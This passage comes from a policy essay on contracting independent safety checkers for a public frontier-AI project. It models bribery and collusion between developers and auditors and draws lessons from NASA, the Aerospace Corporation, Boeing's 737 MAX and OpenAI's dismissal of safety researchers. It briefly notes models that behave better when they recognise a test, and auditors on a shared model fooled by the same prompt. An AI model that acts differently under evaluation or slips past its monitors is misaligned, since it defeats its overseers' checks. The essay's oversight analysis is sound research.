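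The size of the profit depends on the contract. The developer keeps every dollar it saves under a fixed-price contract, but gains nothing by saving under a cost-plus contract, where the government reimburses its costs and adds a set fee. Suppose an easy AI project costs $100 million less than a hard one. A developer that passes off an easy project as a hard one gains $100 million under a fixed-price contract, $50 million if it keeps half of any saving, and nothing under cost-plus. With k at 0.4, the rewards needed for honest reporting are $40 million, $20 million and zero.

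Laffont and Tirole favour moving only part of the way towards cost-plus, because a firm that keeps less of each saving tries less hard to save. An earlier version of their paper, Laffont and Tirole (1988), gives formulas for how far to move. Suppose that, without collusion, the government would let a developer that claims to have a hard project keep 80 cents of each dollar it saves, and would hold back 20 cents to make false claims less profitable. If the agency finds proof half the time and k is 0.4, the threat of collusion raises the amount held back by 40 per cent, to 28 cents, under simple assumptions about effort, so the developer keeps 72 cents. A developer that admits its project is easy still keeps the whole dollar.

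Suzuki (2011), in *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, finds a similar pattern in companies. The more efficiently a manager can make side payments, the lower the owner should set the output target for less able managers. A more accurate auditor lets the owner raise that target, but only if the owner sticks to the original contract after reading the auditor's report.

Laffont and Tirole's model is about costs, so applying it to safety findings is an inference, and a misleading one in at least one respect. In the model, Congress can prevent collusion by refusing to buy from any high-cost firm, because a low-cost firm then has no reason to pretend its costs are high. Cancelling an AI project after a bad safety finding would instead encourage collusion, since the developer would lose the whole contract if the checker reported the fault.

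### Pauses, launch bonuses and test results

A government can apply the same idea to safety by paying the developer during a pause. If the developer's $100 million loss comes entirely from delay and the government pays half, D falls to $50 million. This halves the checker's reward to $20 million and saves an average of $2 million per review. But the government also pays $50 million in compensation in one review out of ten, an average of $5 million per review. It spends more than it saves, unless competition leads developers to lower their bids in return.

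Compensation may also reduce D by less than these figures suggest, because money is not the only reason people want to finish a project. *Corporate fraud governance and auditing* (Pagano and Immordino, 2008) models managers who enjoy running a large business and so resist closing a project even when closing it would benefit shareholders. Such managers may bribe an auditor to keep the project going. An AI developer's managers may similarly want to be first with a new system, and paying for idle staff and computers would not compensate them for coming second.

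Bonuses for launching by a fixed date are easier to do without. If the developer is due $20 million for launching by 1 June, and in late May the checker finds a fault that takes two weeks to fix, the developer loses the whole bonus. If the bonus instead shrinks by $100,000 for each day of delay, reaching zero after 200 days, the same fault costs the developer $1.4 million. A gradual bonus helps less with serious faults, since a six-month delay would still cost about $18 million. Removing the bonus altogether would solve that problem too.

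The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had similar worries when state regulators tied power companies' earnings to their nuclear plants' performance. In a draft policy, it objected to sharp thresholds, very short measuring periods and the lack of a "null zone", a range of results with neither reward nor penalty. Under such terms, a company whose plant is just short of its target might put off a repair. The NRC also objected to inappropriate use of its own performance ratings in these schemes. A power company has more reason to influence an inspector when its income depends on the inspector's rating.

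Many of the power companies that commented wanted the NRC to discourage such incentive schemes or parts of them. According to the NRC, most state regulators that replied said rational incentive schemes did not harm safety, and many said they did not use the features the NRC objected to. The final policy of July 1991 therefore rests more on a plausible concern than on measured harm.

A fee that depends on a single test has the same weakness as a sharp threshold. If the developer receives $60 million for passing one test, it could spend up to $60 million on favours to get a good result. If the government spreads the money over six reviews, each result is worth only $10 million. This helps most when different checkers carry out the reviews, because if the same checker did all six, one deal could cover them all. The government could also pay for the work as the developer completes it, and use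 test results only to decide whether to release the system.

### When a protected developer stops caring

All of these terms weaken the developer's reasons to prevent faults. As in an earlier example, suppose carelessness doubles the chance of a proven fault from 10 to 20 per cent. Care then saves the developer a tenth of D on average. If care costs $8 million, it is worthwhile only when D is at least $80 million.

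| D, the developer's loss from a reported fault | Reward needed | Does care pay? | Unsafe systems per 100 | Average reward per review | Average compensation per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50M (government pays half of a $100M loss) | $20M | No | 40 | $4M | $10M |
| $80M (government pays a fifth) | $32M | Just | 20 | $3.2M | $2M |
| $100M | $40M | Yes | 20 | $4M | None |
| $200M (with an added penalty) | $80M | Yes | 20 | $8M | None |

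If the developer pays only half of the loss, it becomes careless and the number of unsafe systems doubles. The government also saves nothing on rewards, because the checker finds faults twice as often. The extra penalty is wasteful, since the developer was already taking care at $100 million. It would be justified if care cost $15 million, because D would then have to be at least $150 million to make the developer take care. Nobody knows these figures for frontier AI, so a government could easily set D too low or too high.

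American nuclear plants provide some evidence that a larger financial stake can improve safety. Price-regulated utilities sold about half of the commercial reactors to independent power producers, whose prices were not regulated. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at reactors that stayed with utilities, and found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary published by LSE (2014), she attributes the improvement to the profits that an independent owner loses when an incident shuts down its plant. Utilities that could pass their costs on to customers may have had less reason to prevent such incidents.

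The worst nuclear accidents are too rare for a study like Hausman's to show whether they became more or less likely. The results are also compatible with Kofman and Lawarrée's theory, because the sales gave owners more to lose but did not make the federal inspectors much easier to bribe.

A government can avoid part of the conflict by punishing skipped safety work more heavily than bad results. Kessler found that collusion adds no cost when the supervisor has hard evidence of effort, and this holds for any kind of penalty the agent faces. The contract could therefore impose heavy penalties for skipping an agreed test or deleting its records. If the developer did all the agreed work and a fault appeared anyway, the government could pay for the pause. This approach is limited to safety work that the government can specify in advance and verify afterwards.

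For other faults, the right penalty depends on how easily the developer can buy off the checker. If the government could reduce k from 0.4 to 0.1, it could set D at $200 million and still need a reward of only $20 million. That is the same reward as when the government paid half of the developer's losses, but the developer would have four times as much to gain from taking care.

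## Does a second checker keep the first one honest?

Random visits by an independent team make hiding a fault riskier for the developer. They can also put the checker at risk, because a team that repeats the checker's work may find what the checker left out. The government could repeat a sample of the work, pay two checkers to expose each other, or divide the work between two checkers so that neither knows enough to hide everything.

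### Repeating some of the work

Suppose a back-check exposes a hidden finding three times in ten, and the checker then loses $50 million. In those cases the developer loses its $100 million after all, so silence saves it only $70 million on average. Favours of that size are worth $28 million to the checker, since k is 0.4. The checker also expects to lose 0.3 × $50 million = $15 million. If q is the chance of exposure and F is what exposure costs the checker, it will report as long as

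reward for a finding ≥ k × (1 − q) × D − q × F

The reward can therefore fall from $40 million to $13 million.

The saving is smaller if the checker cannot pay the penalty. A firm that earns $10 million per review could perhaps forfeit one fee, which would set F at $10 million and require a reward of $25 million. The government could also exclude the firm from future contracts, but that adds to the penalty only the profit the firm would have made on them.

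The government still has to make searching worthwhile, which adds the same $30 million as before. The total reward then falls from $70 million to $43 million, provided that the checker pays the penalty for every fault that it leaves out of its report and a back-check finds. If the government punishes only proven concealment, to spare checkers who honestly miss a fault, the penalty no longer deters a token search, and the reward has to be $58 million.

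If the second team can prove half of all faults, the government has to back-check six reviews in ten to reach a 30 per cent chance of exposure. At $10 million each, back-checks would add an average of $6 million to the cost of a review and save only $2.7 million in rewards for reporting. They would also uncover some faults that the first checker honestly missed, which might justify the rest of the cost. Reading the first checker's raw results should be much cheaper than repeating its tests, but the government would still need to rerun some tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, to catch a checker that made only a token search for faults.

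### Paying two checkers to expose each other

These figures assume that nobody bribes the second checker. If somebody might, the government could hire a third to watch the second, but then it would need a fourth to watch the third. Kofman and Lawarrée avoid this regress in their prisoner's dilemma article by having two supervisors check each other. Both examine the agent at the same time and report separately. If only one reports a fault, the principal rewards that supervisor, who has the evidence, and punishes the other. If the reports agree, both supervisors receive only their ordinary wage.

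In the worked example, the developer would spend at most $100 million on the two checkers, or $50 million each. Each checker would value its $50 million at $20 million. Let the reward and the penalty each be $25 million. The table shows what each checker gains or loses on top of its fee when both have found a fault in the system.

| | Second checker reports | Second checker hides the fault |
|---|---|---|
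| First checker reports | Neither gains anything | First gains $25M, second loses $5M |
| First checker hides the fault | First loses $5M, second gains $25M | Both gain $20M |

Each checker does better by reporting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both stayed silent. Since both report, the government never pays the reward, and its only extra expense is the second checker's fee.

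That fee is $10 million per review, so a government might prefer to send the second checker only sometimes and raise the penalty to compensate. Kofman and Lawarrée find that this can fail however heavy the penalty is, because if each checker expects the other to take the favour, the two reports never conflict and nobody pays a penalty. If the government sends a second checker after half of all clean reports and tells neither checker whether it is first or second, the reward would have to exceed $80 million when their formula is applied to the worked example.

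Kofman and Lawarrée's solution is to tell some of the second checkers that they are second, without letting the developer know which ones. A checker that finds a fault and knows that an earlier checker reported none can be sure of the reward for exposing it, so it will turn down any favour worth less than the reward. Every first checker then faces a real risk of exposure, so the penalty can deter it. If the government tells half of the second checkers, a reward of $40 million and a penalty of just over $80 million are enough. A small firm could not pay that penalty, but Kofman and Lawarrée have in mind punishments other than money, from loss of face to prison.

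The paper suggests its scheme for the US tax authority, whose staff may not show tax returns to outside auditors. A secret AI project would have much the same difficulty. But the scheme assumes that supervisors never make mistakes, so a disagreement proves that one of them lied. AI checkers would often disagree honestly. Suppose 20 of every 100 systems reviewed are unsafe, and two checkers each independently prove the fault in half of the unsafe ones. On average, exactly one checker will have proof in 10 of the 100 reviews. The government would therefore have to limit punishment to checkers whose records show that they knew of the fault.

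The two checkers must also be unable to talk to each other. Kofman and Lawarrée consider this assumption reasonable when the principal has a very large pool of supervisors, and they note that collusion becomes more likely if the same parties interact repeatedly. There are only a handful of AI evaluators, and they know one another and return to the same developers, so the assumption is harder to justify for them.

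### Dividing what each checker knows

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued for separating regulators in a 1999 article. Kofman and Lawarrée summarise an earlier paper by Laffont and Martimort, in which the gains from side deals rise faster than the amount of information a supervisor holds. A supervisor who knows twice as much can charge more than twice as much for staying silent, so the principal gains by dividing the information between two supervisors.

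Suppose a system has one fault in its cybersecurity and another in how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching. Reporting either fault alone would delay the release and cost the developer $70 million. Reporting the second as well would add only $30 million, because the release would already be late. A single checker that found both could sell its silence on both, so the government would need to offer it $40 million for a full report.

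Now suppose a different checker looks for each fault. If the cybersecurity checker expects the other one to report, its silence saves the developer only $30 million and is worth $12 million to the checker. The same is true of the other checker, so rewards of $12 million each, or $24 million in all, are enough to get both to report. If the government pays $28 million to a checker that reports alone, the developer would have to give each checker $70 million in favours to silence both, and the total of $140 million is more than the cover-up is worth. This works only if the checkers cannot make a binding agreement with each other, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

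Dividing the checking between two teams can backfire when the evidence makes sense only when combined. One team might notice that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and the other might find gaps in the training records. Neither finding would necessarily raise the alarm on its own, and the developer could hide the pattern by buying off just one team. Someone in the government would have to see both teams' raw results and be able to put them together.

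### When both checkers miss the same thing

A second checker also helps less if it misses the same problems as the first. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls it, which technical components it shares with the AI system it audits, and who could have altered its evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Even when a regulator appoints the auditor, the audit gets a 0 if the auditor runs on the developer's own model and relies on the system's account of itself.

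The second respect matters because AI models now do some of the auditing. A prompt that fools the audited model will tend to fool an auditor built on the same model. If two reviewers each miss a fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to an auditor and the system it audits, but it applies equally well to two checkers. In the worked example, p is 0.5, and the first checker misses 10 of the 20 unsafe systems in 100 reviews.

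| Correlation of misses | Missed faults that the second checker finds | Chance that it also finds a fault the first one found and hid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 0.44 | 2.8 of 10 | 72% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 of 10 | 95% |
| 1 | None | 100% |

The 0.44 correlation comes from a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families. Together they provided only about as much information as two independent judges. They were rating generated text, so the figure is only a rough guide to audits. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of checkers would give the government little more than two independent opinions.

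The last column shows that similarity between checkers can help against dishonesty, because an honest second checker with the same tools will probably find whatever the first one found and left out. The government should therefore repeat the first checker's tests to catch a cover-up, and pay for different tests to catch honest mistakes.

Other things that the checkers share do weaken a back-check. If both rely on the developer's logs, the developer can deceive both by deleting an entry. If both regard strange results as quirks of the test, the second will accept the first one's excuse. If such problems cut the chance of exposure from 30 to 10 per cent, the reward for reporting would have to rise from $13 million to $31 million. The government might not notice the change, and would then keep offering $13 million, less than half of what was needed.

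Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate what different audits would catch. In their model, an internal team that uses a second AI agent from the same model family, and relies on the provider's logs, finds 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle see. It catches nothing in half of the fault classes. An outside firm that uses the same model family finds only 8.9 per cent. An outside firm with different models and tamper-proof records catches between 77 and 90 per cent, depending on the kind of fault. These results depend on assumed values, including that 90 per cent of a same-family auditor's misses are shared, so they are illustrations, not measurements. Still, they suggest that a government should ask which models its two checkers use, and treat a refusal to answer as a sign that the models are the same.

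### A small field with shared funders

The people in this field overlap too. Bak-Coleman traced links among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum and found the same names on several boards. For instance, one METR board member had been a founding adviser at Transluce. He writes that many of the groups grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risk. Some of the donors behind the charities have also invested in AI companies. He asks whether anyone would trust oil industry inspectors with similar backers.

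If Bak-Coleman is right, the government could hire two evaluators under separate contracts and still get the same outlook from both. They might concentrate on models that escape human control and neglect more ordinary failures. They might also hesitate to publish something that would upset a donor they share. However, donors who fear an AI catastrophe seem more likely to welcome an alarming report than a reassuring one, and Bak-Coleman does not show that shared funding has changed any finding. He made his map of the links with extensive help from AI and invites corrections.

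The argument for using these organisations anyway is that few others can do the work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have specialised knowledge that lets them think of new ways to probe a system. But both evaluators and companies told NPR that their methods cannot yet ensure AI systems behave as intended. CNBC (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A rule against shared funders or former colleagues could leave a government with no qualified second checker.

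A second checker needs more skill to catch a cover-up than to give a useful second opinion. Suppose the first checker missed 10 faults. An outsider with no ties to the field, who can prove the fault in only 30 per cent of unsafe systems but whose misses are independent of the first checker's, would find 3 of them on average. An expert whose misses have a correlation of 0.44 with the first checker's would find 2.8, so the two are about equally useful for a second opinion. The expert is much better at catching a cover-up, with a 72 per cent chance of finding a hidden fault, compared with 30 per cent for the outsider.

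The pool of potential checkers is growing. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, has grown from 8 employees to about 30 this year. Larger firms with different sources of income are also entering the field. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for work by Accenture's AI business, Faculty, although Anthropic said in a blog post quoted by CNBC that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A nonprofit that depends on donors and a consultancy that depends on corporate clients would probably have different biases, which makes them a better pair than two nonprofits with the same donors.

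### Employees who know

Staff at either contractor may learn of a hidden finding long before a back-check reaches it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an employee tells the government, independently of the back-check. The total chance of exposure then rises from 30 to 44 per cent. If the checker would really lose $50 million, the reward needed for honest reporting falls from $13 million to $0.4 million. If fear of dismissal cuts the chance that an employee tells the government to 5 per cent, the reward needed is almost $10 million.

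OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how such fear could arise. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni lost their jobs on 1 October 2026. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. About a week before the dismissals, its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to that researcher to disappear.

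The researchers deny any misconduct. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He said he never shared company secrets.

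According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация*, Wang said OpenAI had given her access to a manager's email account for recruitment work and that she asked the company to remove her access once the work was done. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the manager immediately.

OpenAI gave a different account in its statement of 9 October, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said that a thorough investigation found the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their open letter disclosed. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said that it agreed with the letter about keeping models monitorable and would keep working with outside assessors.

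The public evidence does not show who is right. Model designs are valuable to rivals, and most companies would investigate staff who sent disappearing messages to an outsider after a suspected leak. But OpenAI has not published the results of its investigation or named the rules the three broke. Balesni and Korbak feared the company would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI still included METR among the four assessors it announced in November, though Apollo's agreement limits private conversations with employees.

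The lack of detail may matter more to the remaining staff than who was right. An engineer who cannot tell which contacts led to Korbak's firing has reason to avoid all of them. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three also warned in their letter of a chilling effect. This is their own account, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff.

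A public AI project could avoid part of this dispute by giving employees of both contractors a protected way to reach a government official with the necessary security clearance. The contractor's secrets would then stay inside the project, so the contractor would have little excuse for punishing employees who made contact. US law already protects employees of most federal contractors when they report a substantial danger to public safety to certain officials. Those officials don't include outside evaluators, so the law would not protect the kind of message to METR at issue at OpenAI.

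The official would also need to see the reasons for a dismissal. The contract could require either contractor to submit its evidence before dismissing anyone who has used the channel, so that someone with access to the confidential facts can judge whether the reason is a pretext. Some employees will make mistaken reports, and a few may report a fault to protect themselves from dismissal for poor work. An independent team can test those claims as it would a checker's findings.

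## How have other public projects kept the checker apart from the builder?

Since at least the missile programmes of the 1950s, the US government has paid one organisation to build a system and another to check it. None of these projects involved frontier AI, but several have run for decades, and outsiders have examined how they worked and where they failed.

### A reviewer that may not build

In 1954 the US Air Force hired a new firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct the engineering of its first intercontinental missiles. The firm set requirements for the other contractors, reviewed their work and agreed not to make missile hardware itself. The other contractors still objected, because they had to show their secrets to a firm whose industrial backer might one day compete with them. The firm merged with that backer in 1958 to form TRW. In 1959 a committee of the House of Representatives recommended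 giving the work to a non-profit body, and in 1960 the Air Force set up one, The Aerospace Corporation.

The Aerospace Corporation reviews the design, manufacture and launch preparation of military satellites and rockets. It is a federally funded research and development centre, a private organisation that works long-term for a government sponsor and sees information that few ordinary contractors could. In return, it must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not compete with ordinary companies for federal contracts. The government pays for its work and can end the sponsorship, which it reviews at least every five years. Congress limits how much staff time the Pentagon can buy from such centres. The companies under review have no say in these decisions. Aerospace advises on whether a rocket is ready, and a government official decides whether to launch it.

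This removes most of the ways an AI developer could reward a checker. A rocket company has little consulting work or early access to offer Aerospace, though it can still offer jobs to Aerospace's engineers.

The best evidence on whether such reviews help comes from the 1990s, when the Air Force cut its technical oversight of launches and relied more on the builders. Between August 1998 and May 1999, six American launches failed, including three in a row by the Air Force's largest rocket, the Titan IV. Reviewers led by a retired general, Larry Welch, blamed poor engineering and workmanship as well as unclear responsibility, and called for stronger government oversight. Military launches became much more reliable after the Air Force restored that oversight. But the Air Force also changed to new rockets in those years, so it is unclear how much Aerospace's reviews contributed to the improvement.

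In one of the Titan failures, a typing error got past several layers of checking. An engineer entered −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 in the flight software, and the rocket's upper stage tumbled and left a military communications satellite in a useless orbit, a loss of about $1.2 billion. Nobody had hidden anything, but the independent contractor that verified the software had tested it with stand-in values instead of the ones loaded for the flight. For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to test a model thoroughly and then release it with different settings.

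### What procurement law forbids

The dispute over Ramo-Wooldridge also helped shape the American rules on organisational conflicts of interest, which now apply to most federal contracts. Lawyers usually distinguish three kinds of conflict. A firm may learn secrets that give it an unfair advantage over other bidders, it may write requirements that favour its own products, or it may have to judge work in which it has a stake. The third, called impaired objectivity, is the main worry with a contractor that checks an AI developer.

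The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the rulebook for most federal purchases. Its current, rewritten text, *FAR Overhaul*, contains a strict ban that fits the kind of work Aerospace does. A contractor that provides systems engineering and technical direction for a system, without overall responsibility for building it, may not supply the system or any major part of it, or be a subcontractor or consultant to a company that does.

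An AI checker could easily fall outside this ban. The rule defines systems engineering as a combination of "substantially all" of five activities, including setting specifications and supervising design. A checker that only develops tests and evaluates the results does two of the five. A separate rule on evaluation services covers firms that assess bidders' offers, which is a different job from testing a model the government has already ordered.

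The remaining rule is a general principle that contractors should not have conflicting roles that might bias their judgement. The contracting officer, who signs for the government, must look for such conflicts early and avoid, neutralise or mitigate any significant ones before awarding the contract. The rules therefore let the officer forbid the checker to consult for the developer, and even restrict the checker's future work, but they do not clearly require either step. They also tell officers to avoid unnecessary delays and burdensome requests for information. The same rules apply to non-profit checkers.

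A company with a conflict of interest often offers to set up a firewall, which separates the staff and files of the two parts of its business. This can protect secrets, but it does little for impaired objectivity, because the firm as a whole still profits from both sides. In a 1995 dispute over military health insurance, a consultancy had helped to evaluate the bids while its sister company was part of the winning team. The Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints from losing bidders, upheld the complaint and regarded a firewall as almost irrelevant to this kind of conflict. An AI checker with one team testing a developer's models and another consulting for the same developer would have the same problem. Passing the conflicted work to an unrelated subcontractor is usually a better remedy.

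**Waivers.** The head of an agency, or a senior official acting for them, can waive any of these rules if applying it would not be in the government's interest. The request must describe the extent of the conflict in writing. The officer keeps the request and the decision in the contract file, but the rule does not require anyone to publish them. Because so few organisations can test frontier AI, an official could often argue that the only qualified checker has a conflict and that the project cannot wait.

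These rules depend heavily on rival bidders to enforce them. A losing bidder has a reason to investigate the winner's conflicts of interest and complain to the GAO. If only one or two evaluators bid for a safety contract, there may be nobody to complain. Rivals are also less likely to notice a consulting deal that the checker signs a year into the contract, so the contract would have to require the checker to disclose it.

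A 2009 law required the Pentagon to write stricter rules for firms that advise it on the engineering of major weapons programmes. These rules barred the firms and their affiliates from taking a significant part in developing or building the same weapon. The Pentagon could make an exception if it needed a firm's expertise and was satisfied that the firm's advice would be unbiased. A public AI project could copy this ban almost word for word. The law also required the Pentagon to get its engineering advice from independent sources, including centres such as Aerospace.

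### Officials, evaluators and job offers

An official who chose the winner of a contract worth more than $10 million, or managed the programme it belongs to, may not accept pay from that contractor for a year. They can still join a part of the company that makes different products. An official who hears from a bidder about a job during the competition must report the contact, and then either turn the job down or stop working on the competition.

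These limits would not cover the staff of a private AI checker, who are not officials. A less well-known rule might cover them. It applies to contractors whose employees help the government manage purchases, for example by evaluating another contractor's performance. These contractors must screen those employees for conflicts of interest, including shares, research funding and negotiations for a future job, and keep anyone with a conflict off the work. The rule is broader than the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist question about simultaneous employment, which missed the job talks during METR's review of Anthropic. The government would probably need to state in the contract that safety testing counts as this kind of work.

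### Which version of the rules applies?

The government has been trying to revise its conflict-of-interest rules since 2011, when it proposed new ones that it withdrew in 2021. Congress ordered a revision in 2022, after what Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse* describes as a public outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies and their federal regulator at the same time. The resulting proposal (Federal Register, 2025) would move the rules to the part of the FAR on improper business practices. It would also let agencies accept the risk of impaired objectivity without a formal waiver, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025). Agencies could then more easily hire an AI checker with a conflict of interest, and it would be harder to find out who had approved the decision.

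The broader rewrite of the FAR overtook that proposal. Crowell & Moring's *Part 3 Focus Points* notes that the rewritten text does not adopt the 2025 changes and leaves the subject for later. Agencies started using the new text in 2025 through temporary "deviations" from the official regulation, but the formal process of replacing the regulation began only in June 2026, according to the White House budget office (OMB, 2026). In September the government proposed the part that contains the conflict rules. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that nearly all agencies had adopted the deviations by then, and that the proposals go well beyond them.

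In March 2026 the official regulation still contained its old *Subpart 9.5* on conflicts of interest, although the Pentagon had told its contracting officers to use the rewritten version from 17 February. DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026) also replaced the Pentagon's own supplement on contractor qualifications, so anyone drafting a contract should check the current wording of the limits for weapons advisers. The revolving-door rules look more settled, since Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* (2026) says the June proposal keeps them. A public AI project that wants firm limits on its checker would do best to write them into the contract, so that they survive later changes to the FAR.

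### NASA's separate software checkers

NASA's Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) programme, which examines software for spacecraft and rockets, is the closest existing match to a separately paid safety contractor. According to NASA OIG's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), an audit by the agency's inspector general, the programme began with the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Two years later, the National Research Council learned that the company that wrote the shuttle's software had also verified it. The council recommended giving the verification to people outside the shuttle programme, and NASA put its safety office in charge of it.

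At NASA, the people who check a project's software must be technically separate from its developers, must not answer to its managers, and must be funded from outside the project. In 2014 the checking programme had 273 people, 224 of whom worked for contractors. So private firms did most of the checking, but the manager of the project they checked did not control their pay.

NASA's chief engineer picks the projects in which a software failure is most likely and would do the most harm. A board led by the head of the safety office then recommends which of them to fund. The programme cannot stop a launch by itself, but it reports problems to the project and the safety office, whose head can object at the reviews before launch.

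The separate budget protects the checkers from project managers, but not from a shortage of money. For 2014 NASA identified 17 projects that needed checking. The president's budget request would have covered nine of them, and Congress added $7.8 million, enough for four more. The other four had to accept the risk or reduce it in some other way. Beard reported in The Dominion Post, a West Virginia newspaper, that the White House wanted to cut the programme from $43.3 million to $13.8 million in the 2026 financial year. Congress has the final say on such requests, but a government that no longer wanted its safety checker could weaken it by cutting its budget, without dismissing anyone.

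A protected budget can also be spent on things other than checking. In 2013 about a third of the programme's $37.5 million paid for its buildings and administration. In 1991 Congress had told NASA to fund a building in West Virginia, which a university corporation then owned and was supposed to maintain. NASA chose to pay the running costs instead, which came to $82.8 million over 20 years, and in 2010 it paid for a new roof. The inspector general estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million over four years by changing the arrangement, and use the money to check more software.

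Some projects went unchecked for other reasons. NASA OIG's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003) found that NASA had not made sure that every relevant project was assessed to see whether it needed checking. By 2014 NASA was selecting projects properly, but when it lacked the money to check one, its procedure did not explicitly require anyone to record why NASA accepted the risk. NASA agreed to correct this by June 2015.

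The communications satellite TDRS-K was one of the projects that missed out on the independent programme. Its managers arranged extra tests by people who had not written the software but were not independent of the project's management or budget. After launch, the software let noise from a sensor interfere with the satellite's path to its proper orbit, and controllers had to send up a correction. The independent programme had listed reaching orbit as a high-risk function and could have examined the code that failed, though the inspector general did not claim it would have caught the fault.

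Nobody seems to have measured how many failures NASA's software-checking programme has prevented. Simply comparing checked and unchecked missions would be misleading, because NASA sends its riskiest software to the checkers.

NASA's other safety staff did not have the same protection. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found that these staff depended on the shuttle programme for resources, so cost and schedule pressures could influence their work without anyone intending it. The board recommended funding them separately.

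Familiarity, as well as money, can make a checker lenient. NASA seems to have fallen into this mild form of capture while overseeing two companies that were building crew capsules. In December 2019 Boeing's Starliner failed to reach the space station on a test flight, partly because its clock was wrong by 11 hours. NASA managers later said they had looked harder at SpaceX's unfamiliar methods and had perhaps not paid enough attention to Boeing's traditional ones.

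### When Boeing's employees checked for the regulator

With the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, the builder employed many of the checkers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' engineers approve parts of a design on its behalf. It used to appoint them individually, but under the system that applied to the MAX, Boeing selected and managed them. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated nearly nine in ten of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing.

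Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published its findings in September 2020. It had obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they had faced undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the agency.

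Two other inquiries supported parts of this account. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities reported signs of undue pressure and recommended open communication between Boeing's delegated engineers and the FAA. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing's structure did not ensure these engineers were independent enough. However, a committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary had judged in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and should continue. It cited American aviation's excellent safety record, most of which the FAA achieved while relying on manufacturers' employees.

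The survey did not cover particular decisions, so it cannot show that pressure caused the MCAS failure. Deception also played a part. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had given misleading information about MCAS to the FAA group responsible for pilot training, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. Boeing's managers would have found it harder to pressure an independent checker, but the company could have misled it in the same way.

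Congress changed the system in December 2020 but did not abolish it. Under the new law, the FAA must approve new employees who act for it and give them advisers they can contact directly. Supervisors who interfere with their work face fines. Before the FAA delegates certain findings about critical systems, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react. Boeing still pays these employees, though. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

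The FAA also took some work back from Boeing. Its own inspectors did the final check on every new 737 MAX from 2019 until September 2025, when it let Boeing do some of these checks again. A government can take work back only if it still employs people who know how to do it.

| Arrangement | Who picks the checkers? | Who pays and can dismiss them? | What can they stop? | What is known of the result |
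|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Aerospace Corporation | Its government sponsor | The sponsor funds it and can end the agreement; Aerospace employs the staff | Nothing directly; it advises on launches | Launches improved after the Air Force restored oversight, but the rockets changed too |
| NASA's IV&V | NASA's safety office | NASA, from a budget separate from the project's | Nothing directly; it reports to the safety office | Useful in principle, but too little money for every risky project |
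| Boeing's delegated engineers before the 2020 law | Boeing | Boeing | They could refuse to approve their part of a design | Reports of undue pressure, and a test result that never reached the FAA |
| The same engineers since the law | Boeing, with FAA approval of new ones | Boeing | The same | Fewer opportunities for retaliation, but not none |

### What an AI project could copy

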